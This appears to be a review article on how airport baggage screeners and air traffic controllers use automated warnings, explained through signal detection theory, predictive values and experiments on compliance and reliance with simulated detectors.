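# Human decisions with AI advice in airport baggage screening and air traffic control

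## Screeners, controllers and the tools that advise them

Airport baggage screening and air traffic control are safety jobs in which people make frequent decisions with help from machines. Screeners inspect X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns, knives and other banned objects. Controllers keep aircraft safely apart, mostly by giving pilots instructions over the radio. Software examines the same bags or traffic, marking possible dangers and giving no alert when it finds none. Some of it also proposes what to do. The person usually makes the final decision, so safety depends partly on how well screeners and controllers judge when to follow the software's advice. Psychologists have studied that judgement for decades, mostly with software that does not learn from data, but machine-learned tools are now entering both jobs.

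### One bag through the checkpoint

Most airports still required passengers to take laptops and other electronics out of their cabin bags for X-ray screening when Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger described the procedure in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022). They did so because a bomb built into a device is harder to see inside a full bag. European rules waive the requirement where the airport has sufficiently advanced detection equipment.

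The machine turns the X-rays that pass through a bag into an artificially coloured image. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, explain the usual colour code. Materials of low atomic number, which include most explosives but also food and fabric, appear orange. Metals appear blue, materials in between often appear green, and anything too dense for X-rays to penetrate appears black. Most objects are partly transparent in the image, so where they overlap, the colour reflects an average of everything the beam went through. An explosive behind metal can therefore appear green, which screeners can generally treat as the least worrying colour. Newer machines show the bag from two directions at right angles, and computed tomography (CT) scanners build a three-dimensional image that the screener can move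 and view slice by slice.

The screener then decides within seconds (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). Donnelly and colleagues put a typical search at around six seconds, though this varies between airports and countries. The screener clears the bag or rejects it, and may reject it without having seen a weapon if it is too cluttered to judge. Rejected bags go to a secondary search, in which another screener tests for traces of explosive or opens the bag by hand (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*). European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about twenty minutes of continuous screening.

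### One flight through controlled airspace

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. A speaker on the FAA's *The Air Up There Podcast* describes who handles a flight leaving Washington. A controller in the airport tower handles it for roughly the first five miles. A radar controller at an approach control facility then takes over, out to 20 to 40 miles from the airport and up to between 15,000 and 23,000 feet. En route centres handle the flight after that, one after another. According to a NASA explainer, each centre divides its airspace into sectors, each with its own radio frequency and one or sometimes two controllers. One controller hands the aircraft to the next whenever it crosses a sector boundary.

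The FAA's order to controllers sets the rules for air traffic control. According to its *Chapter 2. General Control*, the primary purpose of the air traffic control system is to prevent collisions, and a controller's first priority is to separate aircraft and issue safety alerts. Two aircraft are in conflict when they are going to come closer than the required minimum. A controller may transfer an aircraft only after eliminating any potential conflict with other traffic for which that controller is responsible. Unlike a screener, who gives one verdict on a bag and turns to the next, a controller follows many aircraft at once and can correct an instruction that is not working.

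Traffic managers work in some of the same buildings as controllers but have a different job. *Section 1. Organizational Missions*, an FAA document, gives their mission as balancing traffic demand with system capacity. A federal job advertisement on USAJOBS lists their duties as assessing how much traffic a facility can accept, issuing flow restrictions to neighbouring facilities, and spacing, holding or rerouting aircraft. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated, according to NBAA, the American business aviation association. A poor flow plan may cause delays or overload a sector, but controllers can still act to prevent a collision. Evidence about traffic managers' tools is therefore of little direct use for understanding how controllers respond to a warning.

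### Tools that warn, suggest or decide

Most of these tools give warnings. An explosives detection system, for example, is software in a baggage scanner that marks areas which may contain explosive material. Vahčič, Anderson and colleagues (2019) explain the physics in *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*. Compton scattering and photoelectric absorption both weaken an X-ray beam in a bag, and their shares depend on the energy of the beam and the atoms in its path. By measuring at two energies, the scanner can estimate a substance's effective atomic number, the atomic number of an imaginary single element that would weaken the beam as the substance does. The software mainly uses this number and density to detect explosives. It gives a yes-or-no result, and for cabin baggage the scanner also draws a frame around the suspect area.

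Prohibited-item detection works on shape instead. It marks guns, knives and similar objects, and developers have usually trained it on example images. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (2026) explains that shape suits some threats better than others because a gun or a knife is typically a single well-defined object, whereas home-made bombs vary widely and often sit inside ordinary electronics. An airport that wants machine help finding bombs as well as guns and knives therefore needs both kinds of software.

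The best-known warning for controllers is the conflict alert, which signals that two aircraft will soon come too close. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic modernisation, says that such warnings give up to two minutes' notice and that the controller must assess the situation immediately. A patent text at the European Patent Office also lists a minimum-altitude warning, which predicts that an aircraft will descend below a safe height. Runway warnings do a similar job on the ground. In the United States they come from surveillance systems that apply what the FAA's *Briefing Guide* (2017) calls "safety logic" to surface traffic.

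None of these warnings reaches the pilot automatically. A controller who becomes aware of unsafe proximity must alert the pilot at once and, if feasible, offer another course of action. Under the FAA order, controllers also must not assume that a colleague responsible for the aircraft has already noticed. According to a note to the order, reproduced on the website PointSixtyFive, workload, traffic volume, radar quality and available time all affect whether a controller could reasonably have recognised the danger. Aircraft carry separate collision-avoidance equipment that instructs pilots directly through cockpit advisories.

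Other tools suggest a course of action. A resolution advisory is a manoeuvre that software suggests to a controller to resolve a predicted conflict, such as a turn or a change of level. The technical specification for the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.10-02a1 and PJ.10-02a2* sets requirements for detecting and resolving conflicts using better predictions of where each aircraft will fly. IEEE's *Air Traffic Control* describes an American system whose predictions help controllers sequence arriving aircraft. Traffic managers may also receive routing proposals. When software suggests a manoeuvre, the controller has to judge whether the conflict is real, as with a warning, and also whether the manoeuvre is sound, including how it would affect a third aircraft nearby.

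The same scanner can have quite different roles, and in a few arrangements the machine decides. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the flagged image and decides whether the flag is right, so the software only warns. Under automated decision, every flagged bag goes straight to a physical search, whatever the screener thinks of the flag. Under image on alarm only, the screener sees only flagged images. Unflagged bags pass without a human look, so no screener can catch what the machine has missed.

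Automated decision lengthens queues because every bag the system flags needs a search. Huegli and colleagues report in their 2022 and 2025 papers that advanced explosives detection systems flag 75 to 90 percent of explosives and 6 to 20 percent of harmless bags. They say some countries keep on-screen alarm resolution to avoid searching so many harmless bags.

### Older rules and newer learning

Conflict alert and minimum-altitude warnings are rule-based. Engineers specify a separation minimum or a safe height, and the software checks whether an aircraft's predicted path will break it. Improvements often keep that logic and use better data. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters*, tried in Milan, adds information sent from the aircraft, such as the crew's selected altitude and the rate of turn, to reduce nuisance alerts. Engineers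 build a machine-learned detector by training it on labelled images instead of writing a rule for what a knife looks like. Explosives detection is harder to classify. It starts from physical measurements, but manufacturers treat their algorithms as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much a product relies on fixed thresholds and how much on training.

Much of the research on how people respond to advice concerns the older kind of tool, but there is a good case for applying it to the newer kind. A screener sees a frame on an image and a controller sees an alert on a display, and neither sees the computation behind it. If people respond to how often a flag is right, how hard it is to check and how serious a mistake would be, the findings should hold for any software with similar error rates.

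Earlier findings may not carry over to learned tools, because the errors may differ. Someone who works with a fixed rule can learn where it fails, for example that an alert ignores a planned turn. A learned detector may fail unpredictably on an unfamiliar design or an odd viewing angle, and an update may change its behaviour after users have got used to it. Prohibited-item detection also differs from explosives detection in how easily a screener can check it. A screener can often recognise a framed knife, but a framed patch of orange may be explosive or marzipan. It seems safest to expect the general patterns to carry over and to distrust any particular number until someone has measured it with the new tool.

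### Words for right and wrong advice

The same vocabulary serves both jobs. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Screener's example | Controller's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | A flag on a real danger | The scanner frames a block of explosive | An alert marks two aircraft on course to come too close |
| Miss | No flag on a real danger | A bomb in a radio gets no frame | Two aircraft converge and no alert appears |
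| False alarm | A flag on a harmless case | The scanner frames a piece of cheese | An alert marks two aircraft that would have passed safely |
| Miscue | A flag on a harmless spot while the real threat lies elsewhere in the same image | The scanner frames a jar of cream; a knife lies at the other end of the bag | An alert marks a harmless pair while another pair on the same display converges |
| Compliance | Acting on a flag or warning | The screener sends the flagged bag to be searched | The controller turns one of the two aircraft |
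| Reliance | Treating the absence of a flag, or an explicit "safe", as a reason not to look further | The screener clears an unflagged bag after a glance | The controller stops checking a pair because no alert has appeared |
| Over-reliance | More reliance than the tool's accuracy justifies | The screener glances past a gun because a system that detects only explosives has stayed silent | The controller leaves a pair unchecked although the tool has no data on a planned climb |
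| Under-reliance | Less reliance than the tool's accuracy justifies | The screener spends a long time looking for explosives that the system very seldom misses | The controller works out again every crossing that a dependable tool has found clear |

Hits and misses can be counted for the machine alone or for the machine and the person together, and the two counts often differ. If the scanner frames a bomb but the screener decides the frame is a false alarm and clears the bag, the machine's result is a hit and the joint result is a miss. A bomb that the screener notices without a frame counts as a miss for the machine but a joint hit. Studies of screeners usually report the joint result because it determines whether the bomb gets on board.

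Compliance and reliance describe behaviour and are not good or bad in themselves. Huegli and colleagues measured compliance as the share of flagged images that the screener judged to contain a threat, whether or not the flag was correct, and reliance as the share of unflagged images that the screener judged to contain none. A screener with perfect compliance by this measure also rejects every harmless bag that the machine flags. The appropriate level depends on the tool's sensitivity, meaning how well it tells dangerous cases from harmless ones, and on its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct. People tend to comply less after many false alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

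The table is harder to apply to air traffic control because a conflict alert is a prediction. If the controller acts and the aircraft pass safely, no one can be certain that they would have come too close otherwise. An alert may also meet the system's criteria and still be a nuisance because the controller has already dealt with the problem.

### Threat image projection

Real threats are so rare at checkpoints that a screener could go a very long time without finding one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how the system selects a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and chooses a position for it in the image of a passenger's bag. The system then merges the two images, adjusting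 colour and brightness where materials overlap and applying the same image processing to both. The screener responds as they would to any other bag and afterwards learns whether the response was correct.

One purpose is to keep screeners from calling too many bags clear, since people who seldom see a target become less ready to report one. According to Huegli and colleagues' 2022 paper, the method and covert tests, in which officials send simulated weapons through the checkpoint, together raise the share of threats to about 2 to 4 percent of bags. The other purpose is to measure how well screeners detect threats. At many airports under European rules, a screener who detects too few of the fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

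Hit rates on projected threats are a reliable measure of detection only if the images are realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at one European airport rate 600 projected images. They deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed, and corrected the results for this. After correction, 34 percent of images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for trays of loose items and 8 percent for bags and suitcases. A screener who learns to spot the insertion could score well without being equally good at finding real weapons. The raters were looking for flaws, though, and when asked simply whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for only 14 percent. The team concludes that the method still serves its purpose. The airport's average hit rate on projected threats was 88 percent, which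 is best read as a score on this test rather than a detection rate for real weapons.

Threat image projection gives screeners feedback that they don't get from real work. When a screener rejects a passenger's bag, the secondary search shows whether the suspicion was right, and suspicions of explosives are almost always wrong. But if a screener clears a bag with a knife in it, normally nobody finds out. Screeners therefore learn about many false alarms and very few real misses, whether their own or the machine's.

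Controllers handle developing conflicts every working day and watch the outcomes on their displays. This feedback is imperfect because collisions are extremely rare, and when an instruction prevents a conflict, the controller cannot confirm that one would have occurred. But a controller who disregards a conflict alert will see within minutes whether the two aircraft came too close, whereas a screener who clears a flagged bag will usually never learn what was in it.

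## What detection theory predicts about warnings and all-clears

Screeners rarely find out when an all-clear was wrong, but anyone who knows a machine's error rates and how common threats are can calculate how often its all-clears will be wrong. The method comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account from the 1940s of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures work for a human, a machine and the two together. The measures also work for rule-based and machine-learned tools, because they are calculated from only the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

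### Sensitivity and the threshold

Suppose a machine scores each bag for how suspicious it looks and flags every bag that scores above a threshold. Bags with threats score higher on average, but some harmless bags score higher than some bags with threats. Wherever an engineer sets the threshold, the machine will usually miss some threats and flag some harmless bags.

Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups of scores lie. In the standard version of the theory, both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, and sensitivity is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Its symbol is d' ("d-prime"):

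d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.67 for 75 percent and −1.48 for 7 percent. A machine that flags 75 percent of threats and 7 percent of harmless bags therefore has a d' of 0.67 − (−1.48), or 2.15. A detector with a d' of 0 performs no better than chance, while one with a d' of 5 and a threshold midway between the two averages is right more than 99 percent of the time.

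Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false alarm rate but does not change d'. If engineers lower the threshold until this machine flags 90 percent of threats, the false alarm rate rises to about 19 percent. In 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain threats, the machine would flag three more threats and about 120 more harmless bags than it did at the original threshold.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each error costs and how common threats are. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best threshold:

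β = (share of harmless bags ÷ share of threats) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here β is how many times as likely a bag with a threat is to score exactly at the threshold as a harmless bag. A low β means a low threshold. For the machine with a 75 percent hit rate and a 7 percent false-alarm rate, β is about 2.4. When 2 percent of bags contain threats, that threshold is best if a miss is about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower threshold, with its 90 percent hit rate, is best if a miss is about 76 times as bad.

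A false alarm takes a few minutes of searching, while a missed bomb may kill hundreds of people, so designers understandably choose low thresholds. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, describe this as a fail-safe approach to engineering, and think it explains why alarm systems seem to miss dangers less often than they raise false alarms. But real threats are rare, which favours a higher threshold. If one bag in a million contains a bomb, the first fraction in the formula is about a million, and even if a miss is vastly worse than a false alarm, that may not justify flagging every doubtful bag.

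The equal-width version of the theory does not fit human screeners well. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 screeners inspect images once in their normal way and once with instructions to reject bags more readily. Their d' fell under the second instruction, although a valid measure of ability should have stayed the same. This is possibly because prohibited items vary in difficulty, which spreads their scores more widely than those of harmless bags. Several earlier studies suggest that the spread for harmless bags is about 0.6 times that for prohibited items. At that ratio, going from 75 to 90 percent hits would raise the false alarm rate from 7 percent to about 32 percent, compared with 19 percent if the spreads were equal. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always reporting a second measure, d_a, which allows for the unequal spread. If a study reports only d', a drop when screeners get a new aid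 may mean only that they have become readier to reject bags.

### What a flag is worth

A screener looking at a flagged bag needs to know how likely the flag is to be right, which the hit rate does not measure. In the example of 1,000 bags, 20 contain a threat. The machine flags 15 of those and misses 5. It also flags 7 percent of the 980 harmless bags, or about 69. Of roughly 84 flags, 15 are correct, so the probability that a flag is right (the positive predictive value) is about 18 percent.

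Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in general form, where p is the share of bags with threats:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × p) ÷ [hit rate × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)]

The machine in this example gives the right answer for about 926 of the 1,000 bags, which makes it about 93 percent accurate, but four out of five of its flags are wrong. A machine that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate, since 98 percent of the bags are harmless. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a screener should treat a flag. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, advise giving operators clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half the flags are correct.

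A flag that is probably wrong is still very informative. It raises the chance that the bag contains a threat from 2 percent to 18 percent. With the rates used here, a threat is about 33 times more likely in a flagged bag than in an unflagged one. The National Research Council's *Human Factors* (1999), a chapter in an American review of aviation security equipment, points out that clearing a flagged bag is potentially dangerous because explosives are more likely there than in other bags. The chapter adds that a screener who has confidently dismissed a flag must still search the rest of the image, because someone may have packed a harmless object that sets off the machine to distract from a smaller threat.

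### What an all-clear is worth

The machine leaves about 916 of the 1,000 bags unflagged, and 5 of those contain threats, so an all-clear is right about 99.5 percent of the time. But 98 percent of the bags were harmless to begin with, so the all-clear only reduces the chance of a threat from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 183.

Those 5 bags also hold a quarter of all the threats. A screener who never checked unflagged bags would very rarely be wrong about any particular one, but would let through every threat the machine had missed. Both results follow from the same error rates, though screeners mostly see the first confirmed in their daily work.

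The table keeps the machine's rates at 75 and 7 percent and changes only how common threats are.

| Bags with a threat | Share of flags that are right | Chance of a threat in an unflagged bag | Share of all threats in unflagged bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | about 1 in 5 | 25% |
| 1 in 50 | 18% | about 1 in 183 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 3,700 | 25% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 flag in 93,000 | about 1 in 3.7 million | 25% |

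As threats become rarer, flags are more often wrong and all-clears more often right, even though the machine itself has not changed. The first row matters for interpreting research because many experiments put a threat in half of the images. The machine's flags are nearly always correct in such an experiment, but they would nearly always be false if a screener used the same machine at an airport.

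Hits and false alarms are harder to count in air traffic control. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that detection theory normally sorts events into two classes that don't overlap, signal and noise. Two aircraft that pass just inside the required minimum separation are in almost the same danger as two that pass just outside it, yet an alert counts as a hit for the first pair and a false alarm for the second. Nuisance alerts are also hard to classify. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) counts them as false alarms, although they are correct by the system's settings. Counting them as correct may give a very different positive predictive value from the same log.

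### Three ways to use the same scanner

Airports can reduce the harm from false alarms or from misses by changing who looks at which bags. The following figures are invented only to compare the three workflows. The machine flags 90 percent of threats and 15 percent of harmless bags. A screener who looks at the images finds 95 percent of the flagged threats and 60 percent of the unflagged ones. The screener also sends 20 percent of the flagged harmless bags and 2 percent of the unflagged ones to a physical search. The physical search finds every threat in the bags it covers.

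Out of 1,000 threats, the machine flags 900 and misses 100. Under on-screen alarm resolution, a screener who views every image confirms 855 of the flagged threats and finds 60 of the others, for a total of 915. Under automated decision, all 900 flagged threats go to a physical search, and if a screener inspects the remaining images and finds the same 60, the total is 960. Under image on alarm only, the screener confirms 855, and nobody views the images of the 100 threats the machine missed.

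| Workflow | Threats found | Threats found if screeners find only 30% of unflagged threats | Images viewed per 1,000 harmless bags | Bags searched per 1,000 harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution, every image viewed | 91.5% | 88.5% | 1,000 | 47 |
| Automated decision, remaining images viewed | 96% | 93% | 850 | 167 |
| Image on alarm only | 85.5% | 85.5% | 150 | 30 |

The third column shows what happens if an all-clear makes screeners search less carefully. With on-screen alarm resolution, every drop of 10 percentage points in the detection of unflagged threats lowers the total by one point. If screeners stopped searching unflagged images altogether, the total would be 85.5 percent, the same as under image on alarm only, but the airport would still be paying people to view all 1,000 images.

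Automated decision finds the most threats here because no screener can wrongly overrule a correct flag. It also requires more than three times as many physical searches as on-screen alarm resolution. Staff who open so many harmless bags might become less careful, and if their searches became more than about 5 percent less effective than under on-screen alarm resolution, automated decision would no longer find the most threats.

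Image on alarm only, in which screeners see an image only when the software raises an alarm, saves the most work. But if the software detects only explosives, a knife passes unless something else in the bag triggers an alarm.

In its chapter, the National Research Council criticized the FAA for certifying explosives detection equipment without certifying the equipment and its operator together. It treated the equipment's laboratory performance as an upper bound on the whole system's performance. In the invented example, that bound holds for image on alarm only, where the machine flags 90 percent of threats and the system finds 85.5 percent. It does not hold when a screener also searches unflagged bags, since the screener can find threats that the machine missed. Certifying the machine alone therefore doesn't establish whether the system will perform better or worse than the machine.

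### How an ideal operator would use the advice

The workflows above determine who looks at a bag but not how much weight the screener should give to the machine. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied detection theory to people alerted by an automated monitor, as in airliner cockpits and power plant control rooms. Meyer and Kuchar built on this analysis to calculate how much an ideal operator could gain.

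The ideal operator uses two thresholds for rejecting a bag. After a flag, the operator's own evidence can be weaker, and after an all-clear it must be stronger. The gap between the thresholds should depend only on the quality of the machine. If the machine has a hit rate of 75 percent and a false-alarm rate of 7 percent, a flag multiplies the odds of a threat by 75 ÷ 7, or about 10.7, and the operator's β should fall by the same factor. An all-clear divides the odds by 93 ÷ 25, or about 3.7, so β should rise by that factor. A screener who sees a clear outline of a gun should still reject the bag after an all-clear.

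The possible gains are smaller than one might expect. If human and machine each have a d' of 1, Meyer and Kuchar calculate that the best combination reaches about 1.3. When half the cases are dangerous, that is an improvement from 69 to 74 percent correct. Adding a machine with a d' of 0.5 to a human with a d' of 1 gives only 1.08. A human with a d' of 1 who assists a machine with a d' of 2 raises the total to 2.06. Part of the loss comes from the yes-or-no form of the advice. Two equal detectors that shared their full evidence would reach 1.41. Meyer and Kuchar offer a rule of thumb for the maximum:

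combined d' = √(human d'² + machine d'² − 0.3 × human d' × machine d')

An operator who gives the machine's advice the wrong weight performs worse than one who weights it correctly. Trusting a poor machine too much can make performance worse than the human's alone, and trusting an excellent machine too little makes it worse than the machine's alone. When human and machine are about equally good, trusting the machine too much or too little does little harm because relying on either one alone works reasonably well.

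These maxima are probably too high for baggage screening. Meyer and Kuchar assume that human and machine make their errors independently, but an explosive hidden behind dense metal may be hard for both to detect. They also assume that an alert does not affect how clearly the operator perceives the evidence. But a screener who glances at an unflagged image for two seconds has raised a threshold and also collected less evidence, which lowers d' for that bag. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people's sensitivity seemed to differ with and without an alert, perhaps because they paid more attention when one was present. However, a machine that does not improve detection may still be worth having if it saves effort.

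### How far people fall short of the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with ideal performance in three experiments with 113 participants at an Australian university. Participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue dots. A simulated aid that was right 93 percent of the time showed its answer first, and participants knew its accuracy.

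With the aid, participants' hit rates rose from about 82 percent to 90 percent, and their false alarm rates fell from about 14 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. The aid alone would have had a hit rate of 93 percent and a false alarm rate of 7 percent. Participants' d' improved less than half as much as an ideal operator's would have with the same advice. They changed their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. In two of the experiments, the aid also stated how strong its evidence was. That information should have allowed better decisions, but participants appear to have made little or no use of it. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment made no obvious difference.

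A task closer to baggage screening gave a worse result. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images for a knife, again with a 93 percent reliable aid. Their performance best matched the least efficient of the models compared, in which a person defers to the aid half of the time. Under that rule, the joint hit rate is the average of the person's and the machine's, so it falls below the machine's whenever the person detects less than the machine. The match does not prove that participants deferred at random, since other habits could produce the same score.

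People seem to waste more of the advice when it is good. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people used an aid almost ideally when it was close to chance, but very inefficiently as it became more reliable. They could ignore the poor aid and lose little.

A low score can also have two causes, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates. A person may follow the machine too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. For example, a screener who should overrule one flag in five may overrule exactly that many, but clear bags that contain bombs and search bags that contain only cheese. Telling this screener to trust the machine more or less would not help, but better images or better training in recognising threats might.

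### Whether false alarms and misses have separate effects

Joachim Meyer proposed in 2001 and 2004 that people respond to alerts and to silence in two separate ways. After a flag, the only property of the machine that should affect a rational operator's compliance is its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. After an all-clear, reliance should depend on the machine's negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are correct. False alarms should then produce the cry-wolf effect, in which operators respond to flags more slowly or not at all. Misses should make operators check the original information more when the machine is silent, leaving less attention for other work.

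Some evidence fits the theory. Onnasch and colleagues gave students a monitoring task alongside two others. Different groups had alarms that caught between 69 and 94 percent of failures and gave no false alarms. All these groups monitored better than a group without an alarm, but the group whose alarm missed the most failures had to give monitoring more attention and did relatively worse on one of the other tasks.

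Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are separate. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that failed in half of the trials. Some had no aid and some had a perfect one. Two other groups had aids that were right 60 percent of the time, one whose only errors were false alarms and one whose only errors were misses. The effects of misses matched Meyer's theory. People whose aid missed failures tracked the target less well, but when an alarm sounded they reacted in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as people with the perfect aid. False alarms slowed reactions to true alarms to about 1.7 seconds.

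False alarms also lowered reliance, which the theory does not predict. The aid that made false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. They kept checking it, and their tracking was worse than that of students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the constant alarms may have been distracting, or that students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next one. They also suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may have led students to see the whole system as unreliable.

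*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same asymmetry with an aid that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it, after a red or green cue marked each image "threat" or "no threat". The researchers measured compliance with red cues and reliance on green cues by how far each person's threshold shifted from trials without a cue. Reducing the share of correct green cues from 95 to 75 percent had no detectable effect on compliance. Reducing the share of correct red cues by the same amount eliminated reliance on green cues, although 90 percent of the green cues were right in both conditions. Both changes lowered the aid's d' from 3.03 to 1.93, so a general loss of quality does not explain the difference. Visibility alone cannot explain it either, because both cues appeared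 on the screen and students learned after each trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues think people may attend more to alerts, or may fear misses more than false alarms and so stop relying on green cues at any sign that the aid is unreliable.

Compliance and reliance are therefore worth measuring separately, but raising the false alarm rate may affect both. Dixon and colleagues add that their result does not rule out a single underlying kind of trust that appears differently after an alarm and after silence. It is also unclear how the asymmetry carries over to a checkpoint. If false alarms weaken reliance there too, a machine with many wrong flags might make screeners search unflagged bags more carefully. But the students in both experiments learned of every miss, while screeners hardly ever learn of one, so screeners may keep trusting all-clears that the students would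 have learned to doubt.

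## Experiments with screeners: when the machine flags a bag

Professional screeners train for a long time on X-ray images, so they may treat a machine's flags differently from students who look for dots or digits. Several experiments have tested screeners on realistic images of bags. Nearly all come from one group of Swiss psychologists, who work with CASRA, a research centre in Zurich that also supplies training software for screeners. All the experiments simulated the detector. The researchers set its error rates by choosing which images would carry a red frame, so the results are not specific to rule-based or learned software.

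In these experiments the screener decided whether to believe each flag, a procedure called on-screen alarm resolution. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports that airports in most countries instead use automated decision, in which every flagged bag goes straight to a physical search. The experiments are the main evidence on whether the remaining countries should do the same.

### How often screeners believe a flag

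Hügli and colleagues tested 122 screeners on guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger and a detonator, usually connected by wires, and trained screeners recognise these parts well. Bare explosives have none of these parts and often look like any other organic lump. They are still dangerous because someone could add the other parts after the checkpoint. An explosives detection system ought to be most useful for bare explosives, since it does not rely on a recognisable shape.

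The team simulated three machines. The first resembled the two-view scanners then in use. The second raised far fewer false alarms but missed more explosives. The third imitated a risk-based scheme in which the first machine is switched on for only a quarter of bags.

| Simulated machine | Explosives flagged | Other bags flagged | Flags that were correct | Flags screeners accepted | Overall accuracy |
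|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% | about 81% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% | about 92% |
| Sensitive, on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% | about 89% |

The error rates and the share of correct flags imply that about one image in twelve contained explosives, and the accuracy figures are calculated from that proportion and the error rates. The machine that misses four explosives in five has higher accuracy than the one that catches six in seven, because most bags were harmless. The part-time machine's accuracy is also close to that of the machine with few false alarms, although the latter's flags were much more likely to be right. Hügli and colleagues conclude that d' and positive predictive value describe a machine better than accuracy alone. The first two machines both have a d' of about 1.9, so they are in effect the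 same detector at two thresholds. The part-time machine has a d' of about 0.8.

Screeners accepted flags about as often as the flags were correct, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks that they had adjusted their trust to the machine. Compliance counts correct and wrong flags together, so it rises with the share of correct flags even if screeners do not change their behaviour. If screeners always accepted 70 percent of correct flags and 12 percent of wrong ones, they would accept about 28 percent of the first machine's flags and 42 percent of the second's, which is not far from what the team measured. A screener who judged every flag perfectly would also accept flags exactly as often as they were correct.

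With the sensitive machine, which flagged 86 percent of explosives on its own, screeners dismissed about half of the correct flags on bare explosives. At that rate, the screeners and the machine together could have found at most about 57 percent of bare explosives, even if the screeners had spotted every one that the machine missed. Screeners were more willing to accept a flag on a complete bomb, where they could see the parts for themselves. The joint hit rate for complete bombs was between 79 and 88 percent with all three machines, including the one that flagged only 21 percent.

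Screeners accepted correct flags more often than wrong ones, so they were not dismissing flags at random. Their dismissals also saved a great deal of searching. The sensitive machine flagged four times as many harmless bags as the other two, yet the screeners' final false alarm rates were similar with all three and only slightly higher than when they worked unaided.

An earlier experiment by Hättenschwiler, Sterchi, Mendes and Schwaninger (2018) found a similar cry-wolf effect for bare explosives. Their screeners also resolved alarms on screen, but they used older scanners that show a bag from only one direction. Aviation authorities wanted to know whether the problem would persist with two views, which was one reason for the larger study. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had already suggested that screeners send every flagged bag to a physical search instead of judging the flag themselves.

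The effect could be stronger at a real checkpoint. CASRA estimates that projected images and covert tests together put simulated explosives in 1 to 2 percent of bags. At that rate, only about 4 to 8 percent of the sensitive machine's flags would be correct, compared with 30 percent in the experiment. Nobody has measured whether compliance would fall in proportion.

### Bombs inside electronics

The wires and battery of a bomb are hard to tell apart from those of a laptop, so screeners can't rely on the features they have learned to look for. Huegli and colleagues used this in a 2022 study to test whether how much a machine helps depends on how hard the task is. They tested 100 screeners at one international airport, about half of whom had less than a year's experience, and analysed results from 98. Every gun, knife and bomb in the study was inside a laptop or another device, such as a kettle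 or a conference speakerphone.

Two groups saw the devices in separate trays, one without a machine's help and the other with the machine's frames. A third group also had the frames, but the devices were packed inside bags. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The machine framed 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. It was right on about 90 percent of the images, but only 12 of its 46 flags (26 percent) were correct. The screeners with a machine knew its hit and false alarm rates and had practised with it.

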